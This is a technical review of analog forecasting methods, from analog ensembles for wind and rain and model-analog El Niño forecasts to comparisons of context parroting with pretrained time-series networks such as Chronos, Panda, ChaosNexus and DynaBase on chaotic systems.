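The analog ensemble is a locally constant forecast and has the usual bias toward ordinary states. An event that occurs once a year has one or two true analogs in a 15-month archive, so with K = 20 the other members come from weaker events. *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) reports that the method underestimates high winds, and underestimates them more when the archive is shorter or the event is rarer.

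Suppose the model predicts 20 meters per second, but the 20 most similar forecasts average only 16 and the winds observed with them average 15. If observed wind rises by 0.8 meters per second for each additional meter per second in the forecast, a linear correction raises the ensemble mean from 15 to 15 + 0.8 × 4, or 18.2 meters per second. The 2019 study tested its own bias correction at more than 500 US stations. The correction greatly reduced the underestimate and improved the probability forecasts for winds above 10 meters per second.

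Results from Croatia are similar. *Evaluation of analog-based post-processing*, by Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec, found both the largest errors and the largest reductions in error in rugged terrain exposed to strong winds such as the bora. A statistical correction that made strong-wind forecasts more frequent helped with rare events. Most of the remaining large errors came from brief lulls in windy episodes or from episodes that began or ended late. Analogs can correct a timing error only if it recurs in similar situations.

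*Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (2025) describes a system for Hong Kong that accounts for how rare each rain class is when it weights analogs. The system selects 25 analogs and divides each rain class's share of them by that class's share of all days over about 20 years. An analog's weight is the square of its class's ratio divided by the square of the analog's distance, or zero if the ratio is below 1.

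Suppose 25 equally good analogs contain 3 days with 100 millimeters of rain, 7 with 10 millimeters and 15 dry days, and these classes normally make up 2, 38 and 60 percent of days. Heavy rain is 6 times as common among the analogs as it normally is, so the rule gives each heavy-rain analog 36 times the weight of a dry one and gives the light-rain analogs none. The weighted mean is 88 millimeters, while the plain mean is 15. The rule may be sensible for warnings, where a missed rainstorm does more harm than a false alarm, but its output is not an estimate of expected rainfall. The weighted mean also cannot exceed the rainfall of the wettest analog.

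### El Niño forecasts from finished simulations

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Both develop over months in a few large patterns, which makes them much better suited to analog forecasting than daily weather, but the observed record is short. According to IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, the US Climate Prediction Center uses a constructed analog that matches five patterns of global sea-surface temperature over four successive three-month periods, for a total of 20 numbers.

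Ding, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs*, enlarged the catalog instead. Climate centers routinely study their models by simulating centuries of climate under fixed conditions. Ding and colleagues searched four such simulations for months that resembled the observed ocean, then used what the simulated ocean did next as their forecast. Once a simulation exists, a forecast requires no further model runs.

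The squared distance between an observed state x and a simulated state y is

d² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (x_ij/σᵢˣ − y_ij/σᵢʸ)²

where i stands for sea-surface temperature or sea-surface height and j for a point on a 2-degree grid over the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans. All values are departures from the normal for the time of year. Each variable has its own typical variability in the observations, σᵢˣ, and in the model, σᵢʸ, so a model whose El Niños are too strong can still supply matches. Sea-surface height matters because in the tropics it indicates how much heat the upper ocean holds. Matching on temperature alone made the forecasts substantially worse.

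Analogs must come from the same calendar month, so each simulated year supplies one candidate. Ding and colleagues used the longest simulation to test how catalog size affects skill, forecasting 200 of its years from up to 3,800 others. Six months ahead, the best forecasts of central Pacific temperature correlated with the outcome at about 0.81. Skill was highest with 10 to 20 analogs, and most of the gain came from increasing the number from 1 to 5. A catalog of about 500 years gave most of the benefit of the full catalog.

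The distance formula explains why extending the archive beyond 500 years helps only a little. Ding and colleagues estimate that the system has on the order of ten effective degrees of freedom. With d = 10, going from 500 to 3,800 years brings the analogs only 18 percent closer. The analogs need not be very close, because most of the mismatch lies in small patterns that fade quickly, while the large, slow patterns match well. Searching with only 10 to 20 leading patterns gave nearly the same skill.

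For real forecasts, the group took the 15 nearest states from each simulation, with equal weights. They compared the results for 1982–2009 with forecasts from the same four models in the North American Multimodel Ensemble, which start from the observed state. The average correlation between predicted and observed temperature maps, six months ahead and over the whole region, was:

| Model | Length of simulation, in years | Analogs | Runs started from observations |
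|---|---|---|---|
| CM2.1 | 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| CM2.5 FLOR | 700 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| CCSM4 | 1,100 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CESM1 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

By these averages, the model runs did better in three cases out of four, although Ding and colleagues judge the two methods equally good. But in the central Pacific, where El Niño is strongest, the analogs were significantly more accurate than the runs for CM2.1 and CCSM4, and equally accurate for the other two models.

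One likely reason is initialization shock. A model initialized from observations starts in a state its own physics would not produce, so it adjusts abruptly and then drifts toward its own climate. A model-analog matches the observations less closely at the start, but its ocean and atmosphere are already in balance.

The analogs were weaker in the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific. These waters warmed considerably during the test period, but greenhouse gas levels in the simulations were constant. However, Ding and colleagues found that the CM2.5 FLOR model's forecasts for the Indian Ocean improved when they included the early centuries of its simulation, in which the model was still drifting.

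Matching the skill of the model runs is also less impressive than it seems, because a 2017 study had found that a linear statistical model with about 30 degrees of freedom was roughly as skillful in this region as the mean of all eight models in the multimodel ensemble. Ding and colleagues checked for linearity by reversing the sign of the observed state, finding analogs for the reversed state, and reversing the sign of the resulting forecast. The results were similar almost everywhere except in the far eastern Pacific. Analogs do have a practical advantage over a fitted model of temperature, since the simulation also contains the rainfall and winds that followed each analog.

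The analogs require much less computing. Making fifteen year-long forecasts each month of the 28-year test takes 5,040 simulated years, about ten times as many as the analogs need.

### Learning which differences matter

Ding and colleagues chose the region and variables from what oceanographers know about El Niño. Later researchers have used neural networks to choose them.

The Jacobian suggests what such a network should learn. If J is the part of it that describes effects on the target region, an initial difference δ between two states leads to a squared difference in the outcome of about

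|Jδ|² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

This would be the ideal squared distance for choosing analogs, because it ignores differences that die out and emphasizes those that grow or spread into the target region. JᵀJ is far too large to estimate for a global map, but a mask of weights, one for each grid point and variable, is a simple approximation that keeps only its diagonal.

Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, learn the mask from pairs of simulated states. The network multiplies both maps by the mask, computes their mean squared difference, and uses it to predict how much the two states will later differ in the target region. Training adjusts the mask to improve that prediction. The forecast then uses ordinary analogs chosen with the weighted distance.

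For summer temperatures in the midwestern United States one month ahead, the mask raised the skill score for absolute error by 17 percent on simulated data and 51 percent on observations. The authors call the improvement modest. A large percentage gain in a skill score can mean little if the original score was low. The mask's advantage was greater when the forecast was for unusually hot or cold weather, a condition forecasters can identify in advance. Forecasts were best with about 50 analogs, drawn from a library of 19 simulations covering 1850 to 2100.

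A fixed mask treats every starting state alike, although J changes from state to state. Toride, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Using Deep Learning to Identify Initial Error Sensitivity for Interpretable ENSO Forecasts*, trained a network that produces new weights for each state. With 9,400 simulated years as the library and 30 analogs, it reduced the error of El Niño forecasts started in January by 10 percent at leads of 9 to 12 months. Replacing its weights with their overall average kept only about 40 percent of the gain in skill. At leads of one or two months, the forecasts were worse than with unweighted analogs, because the weights that improved longer-lead forecasts selected analogs that matched the target region less closely.

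To test whether the analogs are still needed, the same paper compares their forecasts with those of a similar network that predicted temperature directly. The direct forecasts were better at 3 and 6 months and about equal at 9 and 12, but the network needed separate training for each lead. A single analog search gave forecasts of every simulated variable at every lead.

The test on observations from 1987 to 2020 was less favorable. Forecasts started in May and June improved significantly, but those started from August to October got worse. The network was trained on a single climate model, whose El Niño warming extends too far west, so some of its weights may suit that model better than the real ocean. The weighted ensembles also had less spread and were less reliable, since the training rewarded agreement among analogs whether or not it was justified.

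Fernandez and Barnes (2025), in *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework*, used simulations from 29 climate models to forecast annual temperatures in five regions up to ten years ahead. Many of these simulations include rising greenhouse gases, so the catalog of over 100,000 states contains the warming that Ding and colleagues' simulations lacked. In the scores below, 0 matches the climatology of the previous 30 years and 1 is a perfect forecast. The last column scores the whole range of predicted values, including its width.

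| Forecast | Skill of the mean | Skill of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Analogs, learned mask | 0.256 | 0.128 |
| Analogs, whole globe matched equally | 0.251 | 0.107 |
| Analogs, target region only | 0.152 | 0.087 |
| All simulations for the forecast year, no matching | 0.337 | −0.221 |

Matching with the learned mask was little better than weighting the whole globe equally. The plain average of all the simulations predicted the mean best, which suggests that much of the skill at these lead times comes from the warming trend. The clearest benefit of the analogs was a realistic spread, since the full set of simulations scattered far too widely. From 1994 to 2018, the analogs were about as skillful overall as 70 runs of four models started from observations.

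### Analogs and AI weather models

The analog ensemble's low computing requirements are less of an advantage now that neural networks can produce weather ensembles quickly. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares wind forecasts from two operational ensembles at the European weather center, one from an AI model and one from a physical model. Each has 50 members, and the comparison covers 9,246 stations from July to November 2025. The study applies two statistical corrections to both ensembles, neither based on analogs.

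Correcting forecasts for local conditions is still useful, whether they come from physical or AI models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) applied correction methods designed for physical models to the European center's AI model. The resulting probabilities were about as good as those from the center's main physical model, and adding the AI model to a blend of forecasts improved the blend.

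An analog ensemble should also work with an AI weather model, since the method needs only past forecasts and observations. A fast model could produce decades of past forecasts, which would help with rare winds. Those forecasts would have to cover years outside the model's training data, because its errors for the training years would be smaller than its errors in new forecasts.

Analogs can also supply the starting point for an AI model. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) adds kilometer-scale detail to global weather fields. Its archive pairs 1,000 past global states with compressed maps of the regional detail that accompanied them. For each ensemble member, the method randomly selects a past date with a similar global state, and a trained network adapts that date's regional detail to the current weather. Generative models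 commonly start from random noise instead.

Each member starts from a complete map for one date, so neighboring places begin with detail that occurred together. In the station-by-station analog ensemble, a member's values at two nearby stations can come from different days. A small archive can be enough because the network then changes the analog. But the network is deterministic, so members differ only because they start from different analogs. An unusual storm with few good matches may therefore again get an ensemble with the wrong spread.

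## Analogs against pretrained neural forecasters: 135 chaotic systems

Researchers train an AI weather model on one system, the atmosphere, but they train a time-series foundation model on a huge mixture of unrelated records. They then give the foundation model a short stretch, called the context, of a series that was not in the training data, and it has to continue the series without further training. The context is the only record of the new system, so an analog forecaster can use it as a catalog and be compared fairly with the foundation model.

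In *Context Parroting* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Gilpin tested six pretrained networks on 135 chaotic systems and found that copying from a single analog beat all of them. Networks trained specifically on chaotic systems have since overtaken copying in short-term accuracy.

### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin had noticed that Chronos, one of the foundation models, often continues a chaotic series by repeating part of the context. They turned this behavior into a separate algorithm, context parroting. For a context of L readings, it takes these steps:

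1. Take the last D readings.
2. Compute the straight-line distance from this list to every earlier list of D readings, leaving out those that end within the last D readings.
3. Find the nearest list.
4. Copy the readings that followed it, up to the end of the context. If the forecast has to go further, copy the same readings again.

If the context has 512 readings and the best match ends at reading 312, the first 200 predicted values are readings 313 to 512. The forecast then repeats those 200 values for as long as necessary.

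A list of D successive readings is a point in delay coordinates, so parroting is a locally constant forecast with K = 1. Simplex projection averages over D + 1 matches instead. The exclusion in step 2 acts as a short Theiler window. With D = 5 and the main test's sampling rate, it covers only a sixth of a Lyapunov time, so a slowly changing variable may still match its own recent past.

### The test on 135 systems

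The systems came from a published collection of chaotic equations with three to six variables, from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Zhang and Gilpin sampled each system 30 times per Lyapunov time, which makes fast and slow systems comparable. The standard context of 512 readings therefore covers about 17 Lyapunov times. Each forecaster predicted the next 300 readings, or 10 Lyapunov times, from 20 random starting points per system.

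The five general-purpose networks were Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai, with 11 million to 500 million parameters. The sixth network, DynaMix, is much smaller, and its developers trained it on chaotic systems from the same collection. Every forecaster predicted each variable from that variable's past alone, which handicaps DynaMix because it can use several variables together.

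Zhang and Gilpin repeated the test on parroting and four of the networks with different amounts of noise. The horizon below is how long a forecast stays within a set tolerance, measured in Lyapunov times. The error is in standard deviations of the variable.

| Forecaster | Horizon, 0.1% noise | Horizon, 10% noise | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time, 0.1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.17 | 1.04 | 0.233 |
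| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.491 |

Parroting has a typical horizon for an analog forecast. For 512 states of Lorenz-63 and a tolerance of half a standard deviation, the horizon formula gives about 1.7 Lyapunov times. Surprisingly, large networks did worse with the same data. Noise of 10 percent removed most of the difference, as it does when analogs are compared with a global polynomial fit.

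Parroting, Chronos and TimesFM remained the top three, in that order, when Zhang and Gilpin changed the sampling rate, but their horizons changed. At 50 readings per Lyapunov time, 512 readings cover about 10 Lyapunov times, and parroting's horizon was 1.41. At 10 readings per Lyapunov time, 512 readings cover about 51 Lyapunov times, and parroting's horizon was 4.70. The formula predicts that a record five times longer would increase the horizon by only about 0.8. But the formula does not apply if the record contains no earlier pass through the right part of the attractor, which may often be true of a record of 10 Lyapunov times.

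### A score that penalizes cautious forecasts

The main measure of short-term error was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For a true value x and a forecast x̂, it averages

200 · |x − x̂| / (|x| + |x̂|)

Zhang and Gilpin shifted every series to have a mean of zero. A forecast that has settled at the mean therefore has an sMAPE of 200, the worst possible value, whatever the outcome. Two unrelated values from a Gaussian distribution have an sMAPE of about 144 on average. At long leads, a copied stretch with no remaining skill thus gets a better sMAPE than a forecast of the long-run average, even though its root-mean-square error is worse.

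This matters because TimesFM and Time-MoE, which were trained to minimize squared error, tend to produce forecasts that flatten toward the mean. Chronos was trained to assign probabilities to possible next values, which helps its forecasts keep the variability of the series. Parroting also had the lowest absolute and squared errors at one Lyapunov time, so its advantage at short leads does not depend on the choice of score, but its advantage at 10 Lyapunov times is less meaningful.

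Chronos was more accurate than parroting when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos can continue a local trend, which works better than copying when the record contains no good match. A network may also adjust the match length for each series, while parroting uses a fixed length D. But Chronos could use at most 512 readings, and parroting kept improving with longer contexts.

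Parroting also needed about a million times less computation than Chronos.

### Why a repeating forecast can resemble chaos

Zhang and Gilpin found that parroting reproduced many long-run properties of the systems better than the networks did, even though a parroted forecast is periodic and chaotic motion never repeats exactly.

One of the measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares how much time the forecast and the true trajectory spend in each region, ignoring the order of their visits. A copied stretch consists of real states from the attractor, so if it is long enough, it visits the regions in roughly the right proportions. For an ergodic system, these proportions converge to the true ones as the record grows.

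The same reasoning applies to the spectrum, which shows the strength of each frequency. A periodic signal has power only at multiples of its basic frequency. If the copied loop is long, these frequencies lie so close together that a spectrum estimated from a few thousand readings can look continuous.

In the longest test, the forecasters predicted 9,488 readings (316 Lyapunov times) from a context of 512. Parroting had to repeat its loop at least 18 times. Across the systems, the correlation between the forecast's attractor dimension and the true trajectory's was 0.72 for parroting, 0.52 for DynaMix and 0.12 for Chronos. For the largest Lyapunov exponent, the correlation was 0.34 for parroting and 0.47 for DynaMix. An endlessly repeating signal has no positive exponent, but an estimate from a finite series can be positive because neighboring parts of the copied loop move apart.

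These results show that the context is a representative sample of the attractor, but they are not evidence of forecasting skill. A stretch copied from a random place in the record would score about as well on these measures, just as K randomly chosen states can pass a test of ensemble spread. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that parroting can effectively exploit both short- and long-term measures, and they recommend tests that copying cannot pass.

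### The record-length scaling law

Because the distance to the nearest analog is proportional to N^(−1/d), the one-step error of parroting with a context of L readings should follow

error ∝ L^(−1/d)

Zhang and Gilpin measured how quickly the error fell for each chaotic system, using lists of 10 readings. The error followed a power law, and its exponent had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d. This strongly supports the link with dimension, although a rank correlation tests only whether the exponents put the systems in the same order as 1/d, not whether each exponent equals 1/d.

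They use this law to explain an earlier finding about language models. When researchers gave such models a series from a dynamical system, the one-step error also fell as a power of the context length, even though the models were trained on text. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would other methods, such as a local linear fit, which has an exponent of 2/d under Farmer and Sidorowich's error law. Comparing a network's exponent with 1/d and 2/d could help show whether it copies or interpolates.

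### Copying circuits in language models

Language models contain circuits called induction heads that perform a similar operation. If a token (a word or word fragment) A is followed by B in a text, and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. Parroting does the same with numbers, except that it matches D successive readings instead of one token and accepts the nearest match if there is no exact one.

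Zhang and Gilpin suggest that combinations of induction heads could produce parroting, which would explain why a model trained on text can forecast a numerical series without retraining. The idea is plausible, but their evidence is limited to the similarity between the two operations and the copying visible in forecasts. They did not identify a circuit inside a forecasting network that does this.

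There is also a mathematical connection. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use attention to combine information from different parts of the context. In a simplified form, an attention layer gives the successor of each earlier list v a weight proportional to

exp(u · v / τ)

where u is the present list and τ is a constant called the temperature. If all the lists have the same length as vectors, these weights are the same as those of a Gaussian kernel, because the squared distance between u and v then depends only on u · v. The layer's output is a kernel-weighted analog forecast, with the temperature in the role of the bandwidth, and at a very low temperature it becomes parroting. Attention therefore makes copying easy to learn, but it doesn't force a network to copy.

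### Fluid flow, heartbeats, circuits and oscillators

Zhang and Gilpin also tested four systems outside the collection. Two were simulations: a fluid shedding vortices behind an obstacle, which they reduced to its leading patterns, and 23 coupled Kuramoto oscillators, which influence one another's timing. The other two were measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits and from electrocardiograms. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the best network for each.

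| System | Error, parroting | Error, best network | Divergence, parroting | Divergence, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortices | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) | 0.028 | 0.005 (DynaMix) |
| Heartbeats | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) | 0.065 | 0.099 (DynaMix) |
| Circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) | 0.572 | 0.383 (TimesFM) |
| Oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) | 0.001 | 0.010 (Moirai) |

Parroting was the only method among the top three on every task and every measure, but no method was best on all of them. On heartbeats, parroting had the lowest absolute error, but Moirai and Time-MoE had lower squared errors. Many of the differences are small. For the vortices, the standard deviation of parroting's error was 0.21, ten times the difference between its error and Moirai's.

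The oscillator task is probably a poor test of chaotic forecasting. Copying can give an error as small as 0.004 over 50 steps only if the record nearly repeats itself, and a strongly chaotic, high-dimensional system would rarely do that in a short context.

### Panda and ChaosNexus

Networks trained on chaotic data have changed the comparison. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) generated about 20,000 new chaotic systems from 129 known ones. They altered the parameters of two systems at random, let one drive the other, and kept the pair if its motion passed several tests for chaos. They then trained Panda, a transformer with 21 million parameters, on simulated trajectories.

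Panda processes the context in blocks of 16 readings and combines information from all the variables. Unlike the developers of Chronos, Lai and Gilpin wanted accurate short-term forecasts and chose a design less prone to parroting. They consider parroting useful when long-run statistics matter more than short-term accuracy. On about 9,300 new systems, all derived from 20 systems that they kept out of training, Panda had lower errors than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix.

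That comparison did not include parroting, but a later one did. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChaosNexus*, trained another transformer on Panda's training systems. ChaosNexus processes the context at several time scales and also receives a summary of its frequencies. The training penalized both forecast errors and differences in long-run statistics. Each forecaster received 512 readings and predicted the next 512:

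| Forecaster | sMAPE, 128 steps | sMAPE, 512 steps | Error in attractor dimension | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNexus | 68.9 | 100.3 | 0.203 | 1.2 |
| Panda | 69.6 | 102.3 | 0.227 | 2.4 |
| Chronos, large, further trained on chaotic systems | 69.8 | 100.8 | 0.210 | 2.7 |
| DynaMix | 70.4 | 103.0 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| Chronos, large | 82.7 | 103.0 | 0.219 | 11.7 |
| Parroting | 92.1 | 114.4 | 0.106 | 6.1 |

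Parroting was clearly less accurate than ChaosNexus over 128 steps, but it had the smallest error in attractor dimension and best reproduced the energy at different frequencies. Further training on chaotic systems brought Chronos almost level with the specialized networks, so the training data seem to matter more than network design.

Parroting even did worse here than the original Chronos, the reverse of the 2025 result, though their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The reversal may be due to the test systems, each of which couples two chaotic systems. If both have attractors of dimension near 2, the coupled system's attractor can have a dimension as high as about 4. With 512 independent states, the typical distance to the nearest analog would be about 0.22 of the attractor's size in four dimensions, compared with about 0.05 in two. The test also favors networks trained on systems that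 Lai and Gilpin generated in the same way as the test systems.

The 135-system benchmark would be an even less fair test of Panda or ChaosNexus, because their training data drew on most of the original 129 systems in the same collection.

Liu and colleagues also found that training on more distinct systems made ChaosNexus much more accurate, while longer data from the same systems hardly helped. By contrast, an analog forecaster gets better analogs only from a longer record of the system it is forecasting. ChaosNexus took about 0.12 seconds for a 512-step forecast, so parroting's lower computing requirements matter only for very large numbers of forecasts or on very limited hardware.

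### DynaMix reduced to one analog

DynaMix, which was competitive in the table above, works much like an analog method. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) simplified the network step by step to see which parts it needed. DynaMix mixes the predictions of several small recurrent networks, with weights that depend on the part of the context nearest to the present state. In the trained model, nearly all of the attention over the context goes to a single state. Replacing most of the network's nonlinear parts with linear ones did not make it worse.

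The final version, DynaBase, has one adjustable number. If c is the context state nearest to the present state z, and c′ is the successor of c, the next state is

c′ + α(z − c)

This is the formula for a locally linear forecast with one analog and the matrix S equal to α times the identity. It copies the analog's successor when α = 0 and gives the incremental forecast when α = 1. Hemmer and colleagues proved that using α = 0 on delay coordinates reproduces parroting exactly.

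Copying erases the difference between z and c, so a forecast with α = 0 always ends in a repeating cycle. If α is above 1, the difference grows until another context state becomes the nearest, and the motion can be chaotic. For example, if the context is −1, 1, −1 and α = 2, the next value is 2z + 3 when z is zero or negative and 2z − 3 when z is positive. Forecasts that start at 0.10 and 0.11 reach 0.20 and 0.52 after five steps. The difference between them doubles at each of these steps, but both forecasts always stay between −3 and 3.

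Hemmer and colleagues tested DynaBase on 54 three-variable chaotic systems with contexts of 2,000 states. When they chose α to minimize the one-step error, its median was 0.96, which is too low for chaos. When they chose α to match the shape of the attractor, its median was 1.009, and the Lyapunov exponents of the forecasts correlated at about 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 when minimizing the one-step error. Good one-step forecasts and realistic long-run behavior therefore required different settings, even in a model with one parameter.

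They also compared DynaBase with older analog methods, all forecasting one step at a time. The short-term error below is the average absolute error over ten steps divided by the average change in one step.

| Forecast | Divergence | Short-term error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest analog's successor | 5.00 | 0.19 |
| Average of 3 successors | 9.73 | 0.24 |
| Local linear fit to 8 analogs | 2.25 | 0.01 |
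| DynaBase | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| DynaMix | 3.83 | 0.35 |

The local linear fit, a method from the 1980s, had a short-term error 13 times smaller than DynaBase's and 35 times smaller than DynaMix's. Parroting, which copies one successor, is the crudest analog forecast, so a network that beats it may still lose to a better analog method. The baselines for ChaosNexus on synthetic systems included parroting but no local linear fit.

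The comparison favors the linear fit in two ways. The forecasters had clean readings of all three variables, and Hemmer and colleagues left out runs that diverged, although divergence is a known weakness of iterated linear forecasts. With 5 percent noise in the context, DynaBase's short-term error rose from 0.13 to 0.77.

Higher dimension also helps the networks. On a two-scale Lorenz-96 system with ten variables, Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, had a short-term error of 0.69, compared with 1.01 for DynaBase, but DynaBase reproduced the attractor far better. Similarly, on seven measured series, including traffic, air temperature and brain activity, DynaBase always matched the long-run distribution better than DynaMix but had a larger short-term error on five.

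### Drifting systems and unseen regimes

All of these analog methods assume that the system's rules stay the same. If the average level of a series drifts upward, parroting forecasts a return to an old level. Matching the shape of recent readings and adding the changes that followed, as the incremental forecast does, could correct a simple drift in level, but it would not help if a parameter changed and similar states were then followed by different ones.

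*Noise Titration* (2026) attributes the failures of foundation models on chaotic and drifting series partly to this reliance on repeated patterns. On chaotic systems, its own model, FERN, had errors 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the foundation models. The explanation is reasonable, but many of the networks' forecasts failed differently, by drifting to uninformative values rather than copying the wrong stretch.

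An analog forecaster can handle some changes in a system if it receives the influences driving them as input. In *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2026), the forecasters received these outside influences as additional variables. With them, DynaBase's forecasts settled into the correct final states on a synthetic test. Without them, forecasts kept the overall pattern but were less accurate. In one long forecast, general-purpose models tended to drift toward the mean even with the additional variables. Adding variables can make close matches rarer, so this approach may need a longer record.

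Forecasting is harder when a system is about to enter a regime that its record does not contain. An ecosystem may fluctuate for years and then collapse, and an analog forecast copied from those earlier years cannot include the collapse. Training on thousands of other systems does not reliably solve this. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a model of a food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, both in the safe regime and in the one that leads to collapse, but it could not reliably detect the collapse in longer forecasts.

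Networks can learn strategies other than copying. In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a small transformer that applies the same attention layer repeatedly. Each pass improves a linear regression from one state to the next, using features the network learned in training. The regression uses the whole context, so it resembles a global polynomial fit more than an analog forecast.

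They tested it on the Duffing oscillator, a driven system with two resting positions, at driving strengths outside the training range. In one example, the forecast stayed around one resting position after a single pass but covered the whole chaotic attractor after 32 passes. However, the context came from the new driving strength, so an analog forecaster would also have had suitable states to copy. To test whether the model can predict the effects of a change in driving, the context would have to end before the change.
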